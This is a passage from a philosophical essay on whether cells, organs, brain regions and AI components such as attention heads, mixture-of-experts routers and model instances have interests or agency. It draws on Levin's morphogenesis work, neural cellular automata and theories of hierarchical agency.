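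The long-term effects of treatment are harder to judge, because cells die all the time in a healthy body. In *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, Sender and Milo (2021) estimate that about 330 billion cells are replaced each day, close to 90 per cent of them blood cells. If chemotherapy gives a patient thirty more years, about 3,600 trillion cells will die in that time, a hundred times as many as would die with the patient now. Someone who counted each death as a harm and ignored the life before it would have to oppose the treatment. They would support it if they also counted the lives, provided that a cell's life is good for it overall. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) raises a similar doubt about insects, whose lives may contain more bad than good because they have many offspring that die young. The doubt is greater for cells, because we don't know what would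 be good or bad for them.

A body could not stop these deaths without harming itself. If it kept making cells at the same rate and none died, its number of cells would double in less than four months. But a drug could conceivably reduce the deaths without affecting the person. According to *The “telomereless” erythrocytes and telomere‐length dependent erythropoiesis*, red blood cells live for about 120 days and make up 65 per cent of the daily turnover. Suppose the drug doubled their lifespan and the body made half as many. The person would have as many red cells as before, but over 100 billion fewer would die each day.

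If death is bad for a cell, the pill does a lot of good. At the break-even weight, it would prevent the equivalent of one person's death about every eleven months. If only the total time that cells spend alive counts, the pill does no good. I suspect most people would see no reason to take it, which suggests they give a cell's death far less than the break-even weight, if any.

Ordinary surgery is less of a problem. If a mole contains ten million cells, then at the break-even weight they together count for less than a three-millionth of a person, so even slight embarrassment about the mole could justify removing it. A body has far fewer organs than cells, so each organ could count for much more. If there were eighty, each could count for one per cent of a person, and together they would still count for less than the person. Removing a diseased gallbladder would still be right, but the loss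 to the gallbladder would no longer be negligible.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of the brain's hemispheres to stop severe seizures, and the patient remains conscious with the other. In *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, Blackmon (2016) argues that if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, a typical human brain hosts many minds at once. The remaining hemisphere was much the same before the operation, so it should have had a mind then too, and so should the hemisphere that the surgeon removes. If so, removing that hemisphere helps the patient by ending another mind. One can avoid this conclusion by holding that a hemisphere has no mind of its own while it is part of a larger mind, as integrated information theory's exclusion rule can imply.

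Parts of a brain might also conflict in everyday life. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, explores a view that gives the brain's systems for pleasure and pain more weight than the systems that override them. On this view, a runner's pain at the end of a marathon could count for more than her decision to finish.

### Small probabilities and very large numbers

Someone can think it very unlikely that cells have interests without being certain that they have none. If $p$ is the probability that they do, $w$ the weight each cell would then have, and $N$ the number of cells, their total expected weight is $p \times w \times N$. With a probability of one in a million and a weight of one millionth of a person, a man's 36 trillion cells have a total expected weight of 36 people.

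Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, work through similar sums for groups of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, enough for about 400 groups the size of a chicken's brain. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such groups would be conscious on their own and, if so, a 20 per cent chance that they remain conscious inside a larger brain. The expected number of conscious subjects in a human brain is then

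$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 400 + 0.96 \times 1 \approx 17$$

The result is more extreme for groups of 10,000 neurons, about as many as a small insect's brain has. There could be 8.6 million such groups, so even if three assumptions each have only a 5 per cent chance of being true, the expected number is about 1,076.

Sebo calls the microbial version of this problem "Pascal's bugging", after Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a mugger asks for ten dollars and promises to return with a much larger sum. You don't believe him, so he promises more. If his promises grow faster than your doubts, the expected value of paying him eventually exceeds ten dollars. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept such conclusions in theory. He considers it rash to rule out that microbes are sentient, and finds it more plausible that their expected welfare is too low to dominate.

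Cells of the same type probably either all have interests or all lack them, so a small chance that they have interests is unlike a large number of independent risks. If each of 36 trillion bolts had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, about 36 million would almost certainly be faulty, and it would make sense to prepare for that. A person who makes large sacrifices for cells, however, will most likely have achieved nothing. This makes the policy a gamble, but that alone does not make it irrational, since people sensibly buy insurance that they will probably never use.

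*The train to crazy town* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Thomas Hurka that shows how far such gambles can go. A button has a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the good in existence and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Each press raises the expected amount of good by 2 per cent, so someone who maximises expected value should keep pressing. After ten presses, the chance that anything still exists is about 0.1 per cent. Ignoring very small probabilities would not help here, because 49 per cent is not small. That rule would stop the mugger, but it requires a cutoff, and any choice of cutoff seems arbitrary.

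Fischer and colleagues give more practical reasons for caution. Their probabilities are guesses that a new argument could easily change, and other guesses could support the opposite conclusion. For instance, small brains might have the most intense feelings because they have fewer ways to moderate them. We may also have no idea whether an action helps or harms the hidden subjects, in which case the possible benefits and harms cancel out in expectation. Cells raise the same problem, since chemotherapy could be very good or very bad for them depending on whether we count their lives or only their deaths. Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting on the hypothesis of conscious subsystems for now.

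They add that theories permissive enough to imply many minds in one brain also make it more likely that small animals are conscious. The average human body carries an estimated 1.5 to 2.5 million mites, which are separate animals with their own nervous systems. Someone who wants to act on a small chance that some interests have been overlooked would have better reason to start with the mites than with skin cells.

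## What does nested biological agency suggest about components of AI systems?

Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist in Rome, and Michael Levin think that engineers could build better AI by imitating how bodies form. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* sets out five design principles drawn from living things. Organisms keep themselves going and set their own goals from the start. They grow by assembling parts that are already active. They constantly rebuild themselves. They exploit physical constraints, much as some walking robots use gravity and the shape of their legs in place of a controller. Finally, their parts signal to one another continuously, so a goal of the whole organism can guide parts that have no record of it.

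Pezzulo and Levin contrast biology with most current AI, in which designers fix a network's connections and learning rules and the parts have "very little autonomy". They think this is why nothing in a robot yet corresponds to cancer, though they add that this could change. Levin's laboratory has a research agreement with Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to develop AI inspired by biology, so the laboratory may benefit if the approach is widely adopted.

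"Very little autonomy" fairly describes the parts inside a neural network, but not the members of a team of AI agents, each of which is a complete language model that can plan, write software and test it on its own.

Pezzulo and Levin also concede that nesting "does not necessarily imply progression toward wider agency". Levels can compete or lose contact with one another, and a larger agent can be less capable than its members. For example, a residents' association has goals, but most residents pursue more ambitious ones at work. We can therefore infer little about what any level of an AI system can do from the fact that the system has parts within parts.

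*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, draws a closer parallel between living things and AI systems. It argues that both build internal maps of a problem and move through them by repeatedly reducing error. Its examples include planarians, which adjust their gene expression to survive barium, and transformers, the networks behind most language models, which revise their representation of each word based on its context.

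The parallel is strongest while a transformer is being trained. Training software compares the network's predictions with the actual next word and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Once training ends, the standard design has no component that measures how far a prediction is from the right word. Each layer still changes the representation in ways that usually help the prediction, but as the example of the marble in the bowl showed, that alone does not make the changes error correction.

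### A lizard made of identical cells

A neural cellular automaton is a simulated tissue in which every cell runs the same small neural network. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced a version in 2020 that grows a picture from a single cell. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026), Masumori, Sato and Ikegami used it to grow a lizard of about 500 living cells.

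Each cell's state $s_i$ is a list of 16 numbers. Four describe its colour and transparency, and one of these also determines whether the cell counts as alive. The other twelve have no assigned meaning, so the network can use them as memory or as signals. At each step, a cell that updates follows the rule

$$s_i(t+1) = s_i(t) + f\big(s_i(t),\ \text{states of the eight neighbours}\big)$$

where $f$ is the shared network, with about 8,000 adjustable numbers. In most of the experiments, each cell had an 80 per cent chance of updating at any step, so the cells did not depend on a common clock.

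During training, software compared the grown picture with the target and adjusted $f$ to reduce the difference. It also cut holes in some of the lizards so that $f$ would learn to repair them. After training, no cell has access to the target picture and nothing compares the lizard with it, but the cells' local adjustments still tend to restore the lizard.

Masumori and colleagues tested how much of the lizard takes part in a repair. They erased all the cells within five pixels of a point, then blocked very small updates, but not larger ones, in cells beyond a chosen distance from the wound. Repair was significantly worse when the unblocked zone had a radius of 13 pixels or less. At 14 pixels, which included about 74 per cent of the living cells, the difference was no longer significant. Repair thus involves cells far from the wound, although each cell senses only its immediate neighbours.

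Masumori and colleagues think that the cells' constant small fluctuations help coordinate repair. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the block also stopped distant cells from making small, useful corrections. They also tested only eight trained networks, too few to conclude that the remaining quarter of the cells contribute nothing.

Other automata recover from different kinds of damage. In *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025), one network grew all ten digits, using a code that specified which digit to form. When the researchers deleted half of a digit's active pixels at random, it recovered almost perfectly within 48 steps. But *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found repair less reliable for larger wounds. In *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025), a standard automaton could drift away from its picture after damage,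 whereas versions that combined several update rules overshot at first but then returned to it.

In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025) put an automaton into physical cubes, each with a small computer that exchanges messages with its neighbours. They built a plane, a guitar, a boat and a table, using 26 to 197 cubes for each. In every test without faults, all the cubes agreed on the correct shape within about three minutes. Disabling 15 per cent of the cubes had little effect on the plane or boat, but one faulty cube in the guitar's neck could cut off communication between its two ends.

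The cubes cannot move, so Moreno and colleagues studied repair in simulation. Each simulation started from a small cluster of cells. Each cell indicated the direction in which a neighbour was missing, and the software added a cell there. With the largest networks, average accuracy ranged from 0.64 for houses to 0.95 for boats, although the training had never included clusters this small. However, the researchers gave the cells an encoded description of the finished shape, and nobody has found such a description in an axolotl.

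The lizard is more informative about the axolotl because the lizard's cells receive no such description. It shows that purely local rules can restore an anatomy after injury, as critics of stored anatomical targets argue. But it also shows that a target can exist without being in a particular place. Researchers can read every number in the lizard's network, yet no single number or group of numbers is a picture of a lizard.

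Even a target spread across a network may have a simple control. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, kept the weights $W$ of a trained automaton fixed and added a correction:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,u v^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are lists of numbers that the researchers trained, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. One correction changed the picture's height and another changed its width. Corrections learned on one picture also resized very different pictures if their networks shared the same underlying weights. In a network like the lizard's, the larger layer has 6,144 weights, but $u$ and $v$ together contain only 176 numbers.

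This suggests how a small change in gene regulation might resize an animal while keeping its proportions. It is less like the planarian experiments, in which a temporary drug treatment changed what the worms regrew without changing their genes. The code in *Conditional Morphogenesis* matches those experiments more closely because it changes the outcome without changing the network.

### Numbers that sort themselves

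Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, used an even simpler model of organs finding their places. A sorting algorithm puts a list of numbers in order, and normally one program moves them all. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number its own rule and ran all the rules in parallel.

Under the bubble rule, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller. The insertion rule is similar, but a number moves only left, and only once the numbers to its left are in order. Under the selection rule, a number's target is initially the leftmost position, and if a smaller number is already there, the target shifts one position to the right.

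The researchers then made some of the numbers defective. These "frozen" numbers could not start a swap, and some could not be moved by others either. The table shows how many numbers in the final list, on average, were smaller than the one immediately to their left.

| Frozen numbers | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
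| 2 | 0.80 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The self-moving versions made fewer errors than the centrally controlled ones, but how well they performed depended on the defect. An immovable number blocks the others under the bubble rule, because they can swap only with their neighbours, but under the selection rule they can swap across it.

Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the lists show "delayed gratification", meaning they temporarily become less ordered to make progress later. Under the bubble rule, their measure of this rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. They take the increase as evidence that the backtracking is a response to obstacles.

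A list of four numbers shows what the score measures. In 2, 4, 1, 3, there is one place where a number is smaller than the one on its left. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, which has two such places, so the list appears less sorted, but two more swaps put it in order.

Another way to measure disorder is to count every pair in the wrong order, whether or not the two numbers are neighbours. The original list has three such pairs, and each swap removes exactly one, as does every swap under the bubble and insertion rules, with or without frozen numbers. The results for complete lists are consistent with this: a random list of 100 numbers has 2,475 such pairs on average, and sorting took an average of 2,449 swaps under the bubble rule and 2,483 under the insertion rule. By this measure no swap makes a list less sorted, so the lists' "delayed gratification" comes from the choice of measure.

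Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in the centrally controlled versions. They also acknowledge that their rules don't check whether a move has helped, and call them "purely open-loop with no feedback". That slightly overstates the lack of feedback, since each number responds to a neighbour that is out of order and stops when the order is right. "Competency" is a reasonable word if it means that the list reliably gets sorted despite some defects, but it is misleading if it suggests that the list finds a way around a problem.

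Measuring efficiency, as Chis Ciure and Levin propose for living systems, would not settle the matter. Randomly shuffling 100 numbers until they were in order would take about $10^{158}$ attempts on average, so the bubble rule is far more efficient. But a programmer designed the rule to sort lists, and its efficiency doesn't show whether it can handle anything else.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed numbers that followed different rules. The lists were still sorted, and numbers with the same rule tended to cluster together during sorting, although no number could detect another's rule. In mixtures of bubble and selection, the share of neighbours with the same rule peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where all the numbers followed one rule and the labels were arbitrary. For insertion and selection, the share peaked at 0.69 in the mixture and 0.57 in the control.

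Speed probably explains the clustering. Selection lists need fewer than half as many swaps as the others, so numbers that follow the selection rule reach their places sooner. Fast and slow runners who start a race mixed together also separate into groups, even if they have no preference for running with others of similar speed. When Zhang and colleagues allowed repeated values, so that clusters could survive in a sorted list, clusters lasted to the end only in mixtures that included selection. They accept that speed could explain this, but they later describe the numbers as acting as if they had a strong affinity for their own kind.

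A forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, relays an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall. Hall argues that once each number follows its own rule, the researchers are no longer studying the classical algorithm, and that people have known for decades that simple local rules can produce unexpected patterns. This is a good objection to presenting the clusters as a hidden ability of familiar algorithms, since a centrally controlled list cannot contain a mixture of rules.

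When half the rules sorted upwards and half downwards, the lists settled at between 38 and 74 per cent sorted, depending on the mixture of rules. The parts had incompatible goals, and nothing in the list could resolve the conflict.

### Four questions to ask about a component

The experiments on cells and tissues suggest four questions about a component of an AI system:

1. Does it have its own error signal, as a thermostat does?
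2. Can someone change its setpoint without rewiring it?
3. Does it correct disturbances that it has not met before, as planarians do in barium?
4. What does it do when separated from the rest, as frog skin cells were when they formed xenobots?

An automaton cell is one component to try them on. Three others come from language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. An *attention head* is a part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens. For token $i$, it computes

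$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information available from token $j$, and the weights $a_{ij}$, which add up to 1, reflect how relevant that token is. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain several alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Finally, a *model instance* is a running copy of a whole language model, with its own instructions and its own record of the work so far.

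| Question | Automaton cell | Attention head | Expert | Model instance in a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own error signal? | Only in some designs, such as the simulated cells that signal missing neighbours | No | No | Yes, for example a failed software test |
| Setpoint open to change without rewiring? | Yes, if the cells receive a code for the shape | It has no setpoint | It has no setpoint | Yes, by written instruction |
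| Corrects new disturbances? | Sometimes, together with other cells | The wider network may compensate | The wider network may compensate | Often |
| What does it do alone? | A seed cell can grow the whole picture | It computes an output that nothing uses | It computes an output that nothing uses | It can go on working |

An experiment on attention heads shows why it matters which level one tests. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they disabled these heads, others that had contributed little did much of the copying instead.

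This looks like a tissue compensating for lost cells. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout could still cause compensation in models that use it, but the network plausibly has some ability to absorb damage it was not trained for. The backup heads need no goal of their own, because each may just be responding to the changed numbers it receives.

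Experts come closer to having a regulated quantity. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues described how a router tends to favour a few experts, which then receive more training, improve faster, and attract even more tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, counters this with a separate adjustment for each expert. The training software makes the router less likely to choose an expert that receives more than its share of tokens, and more likely to choose one that receives too few.

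This is a control loop with a setpoint, an error and a correction, but the training software runs it. The expert neither measures its workload nor does anything to change it. Similarly, when a machine keeps a patient's blood pressure steady, the patient's body is not doing the regulating.

A model instance passes all four tests much more clearly. If it is writing a program and a test fails, it can read the error message and revise the code. A user can give it a different goal in one sentence. If the rest of the team stops, it can often finish the task alone. In this respect, a team of instances is more like *Dictyostelium*, the soil amoebae that feed separately and then gather to form a stalk, than like a liver.

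Similar experiments could help answer the separate question of whether the team is also an agent. Researchers could stop one instance halfway through a task and see whether the others take over its work, or insert a false report and see whether the team discovers and corrects it. They should also find out how any recovery happens, because if one coordinating instance does all the reassigning, the ability to recover may belong mainly to that instance.

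### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these components maintains itself as a living cell does. The automaton comes closest in appearance. One of its cells counts as alive only if it or a neighbour has a high enough value on one of its 16 numbers, so the cells help keep one another alive, which resembles organisational closure. But the computer supplies the grid, the shared network and the rule for dying, and the automaton's cells cannot wear these out or repair them.

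Attention heads and experts also have no free-living ancestors, unlike the cells in a body. Levin describes cancer as a return to those ancestors' goals. An attention head usually starts as random numbers inside its network, so if it malfunctions, it has no earlier independent behavior to return to. A model instance has a comparable history, because the same model can usually work alone before anyone puts it in a team.

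The way training works removes another source of conflict. In its simplest form, training changes each adjustable number $\theta$ in a network by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

where $L$ is the error of the whole network's output and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A head changes only in ways that should reduce this overall error, and it cannot leave more copies of itself by harming the others.

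Natural selection shapes a body's cells mainly through the success of the whole organism, much as training shapes a network's components through the performance of the whole network. The important difference is that cells can also compete to leave descendants within a body, as they do in a tumour. Components of a network can compete too, but for training rather than descendants. In a mixture-of-experts network, for example, the experts selected more often receive more training.

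Biological and AI systems may also differ in how much more agency a whole has than its parts. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reads Levin's claim that agents consist of agents as partly metaphorical. On this reading, there is no sharp line between agents and other things, and a system with a given degree of agency consists of parts with only slightly less. A language model does not fit this pattern well, because it can plan and write software while its attention heads compute weighted averages. If that difference counts as a large jump in agency, a system can be capable without having capable parts.

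*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that living things also differ in how they use noise. On this view, coherent agency in living systems emerges from forces at smaller scales and makes use of fluctuations, whereas conventional digital systems only represent probabilities. Masumori and colleagues complicate this contrast with their finding that the lizard's cells keep fluctuating even when every cell updates at every step and no randomness is left. A digital system can therefore also generate internal variation, but it is still uncertain whether it uses that variation as living tissue does.

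### Theories of agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that the field lacks a good mathematical theory of systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. He calls the whole a superagent and the parts its subagents. A corporation is a good example, since one can often predict what it will do from its goals and its beliefs about the market. Treating a random crowd as an agent predicts its movements less well than looking at the behaviour of the individuals and the physics of crowding.

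Game theory offers only part of what Kulveit wants. It usually starts with a fixed list of players and works out how they will treat one another. This may not be enough, because in the quail embryo the number of individuals depends on how the cells interact. A theory of nested agents therefore has to explain how many players there are as well as what they do.

Richard Ngo, who formerly worked at OpenAI, proposes coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a group of cooperating subagents. In his profile for the MATS research programme, he says that existing theories of agency poorly describe agents that merge with, threaten or model one another.

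A simple example shows how a coalition can differ from a single agent. Suppose that one subagent values outcome A at 1 and B at 0, while another values B at 1 and A at 0. An agent that maximises the sum of these values gives A and B a value of 1 each. It must give a fair coin toss between them the same value:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 1$$

An agent that maximises a single expected value has no reason to prefer tossing a coin between two options over picking one. A coalition of two members might still prefer the toss because it gives both an equal chance, just as two friends with one concert ticket might toss for it. A theory that describes every agent as this kind of maximiser would miss the coalition's preference.

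Coalitions are a natural model for a team of AI instances with different instructions, but they fit tissues less well. Cells in an embryo respond to tension and chemical signals, and nobody has shown that they have the stable preferences that bargaining requires. A theory that covers both AI teams and tissues would have to allow for parts whose goals change when they join a whole.

*A Phylogeny of Agents* considers a company run entirely by AI systems. One could describe it as a market, as a system that predicts its surroundings, or as a single agent maximising some quantity. The company might count as aligned with human wishes under one description and misaligned under another. Disturbing it could help choose between the descriptions. If it is a market, for example, removing one AI system should shift that system's work to whichever competitor offers the best terms, without a central planner.

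Few people work on these theories. *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work in the area that includes Kulveit's and Ngo's projects.

### Would any of these components matter morally?

If moral status depends on feeling, the four questions help very little. A thermostat has an error signal and an adjustable setpoint, but few people think it feels anything. There is also no good evidence that a list of 16 numbers or a weighted average feels anything. For a model instance, the main question is whether the language model can have experiences, and adding it to a team does not obviously change the answer.

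Views that base interests on goals or functions differ on which components have interests. Training keeps an attention head's settings because of what they contribute, so a broad version of Basl's account, covering both natural selection and design, might grant the head a welfare of its own. Basl would still deny that this gave the head moral status, as he does with corkscrews. On Moosavi's account, the head's function would be derivative, because it depends on the head's usefulness to the network or its users. If interests require self-maintenance, none of the four components has any.

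If agency could matter without feeling, a model instance has the strongest claim to matter. Researchers could adapt the experiment in which rats stopped pressing a lever for food that had made them ill. They might ask an instance to collect a file, then mention in a separate message that the file is now useless, and see whether it stops looking. Many instances would probably pass, whereas nobody has shown that a neutrophil could pass such a test.

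However, language models learn from text written by people who have desires. An instance could pass the test by reproducing how people behave, so passing would be weaker evidence of a desire in the instance than in a rat. A supporter of the view could reply that a state that guides behaviour in the same way is a desire, wherever it came from.

If AI instances had interests, it would be unclear how many subjects a team of them contained, because a thousand instances of one model share the same weights and differ only in their instructions and records. The same problem arises for overlapping minds in a body. It would also be unclear what harms an instance. A cell's death is permanent, but an operator can stop an instance, save its record and resume the work a year later, perhaps in several copies at once.
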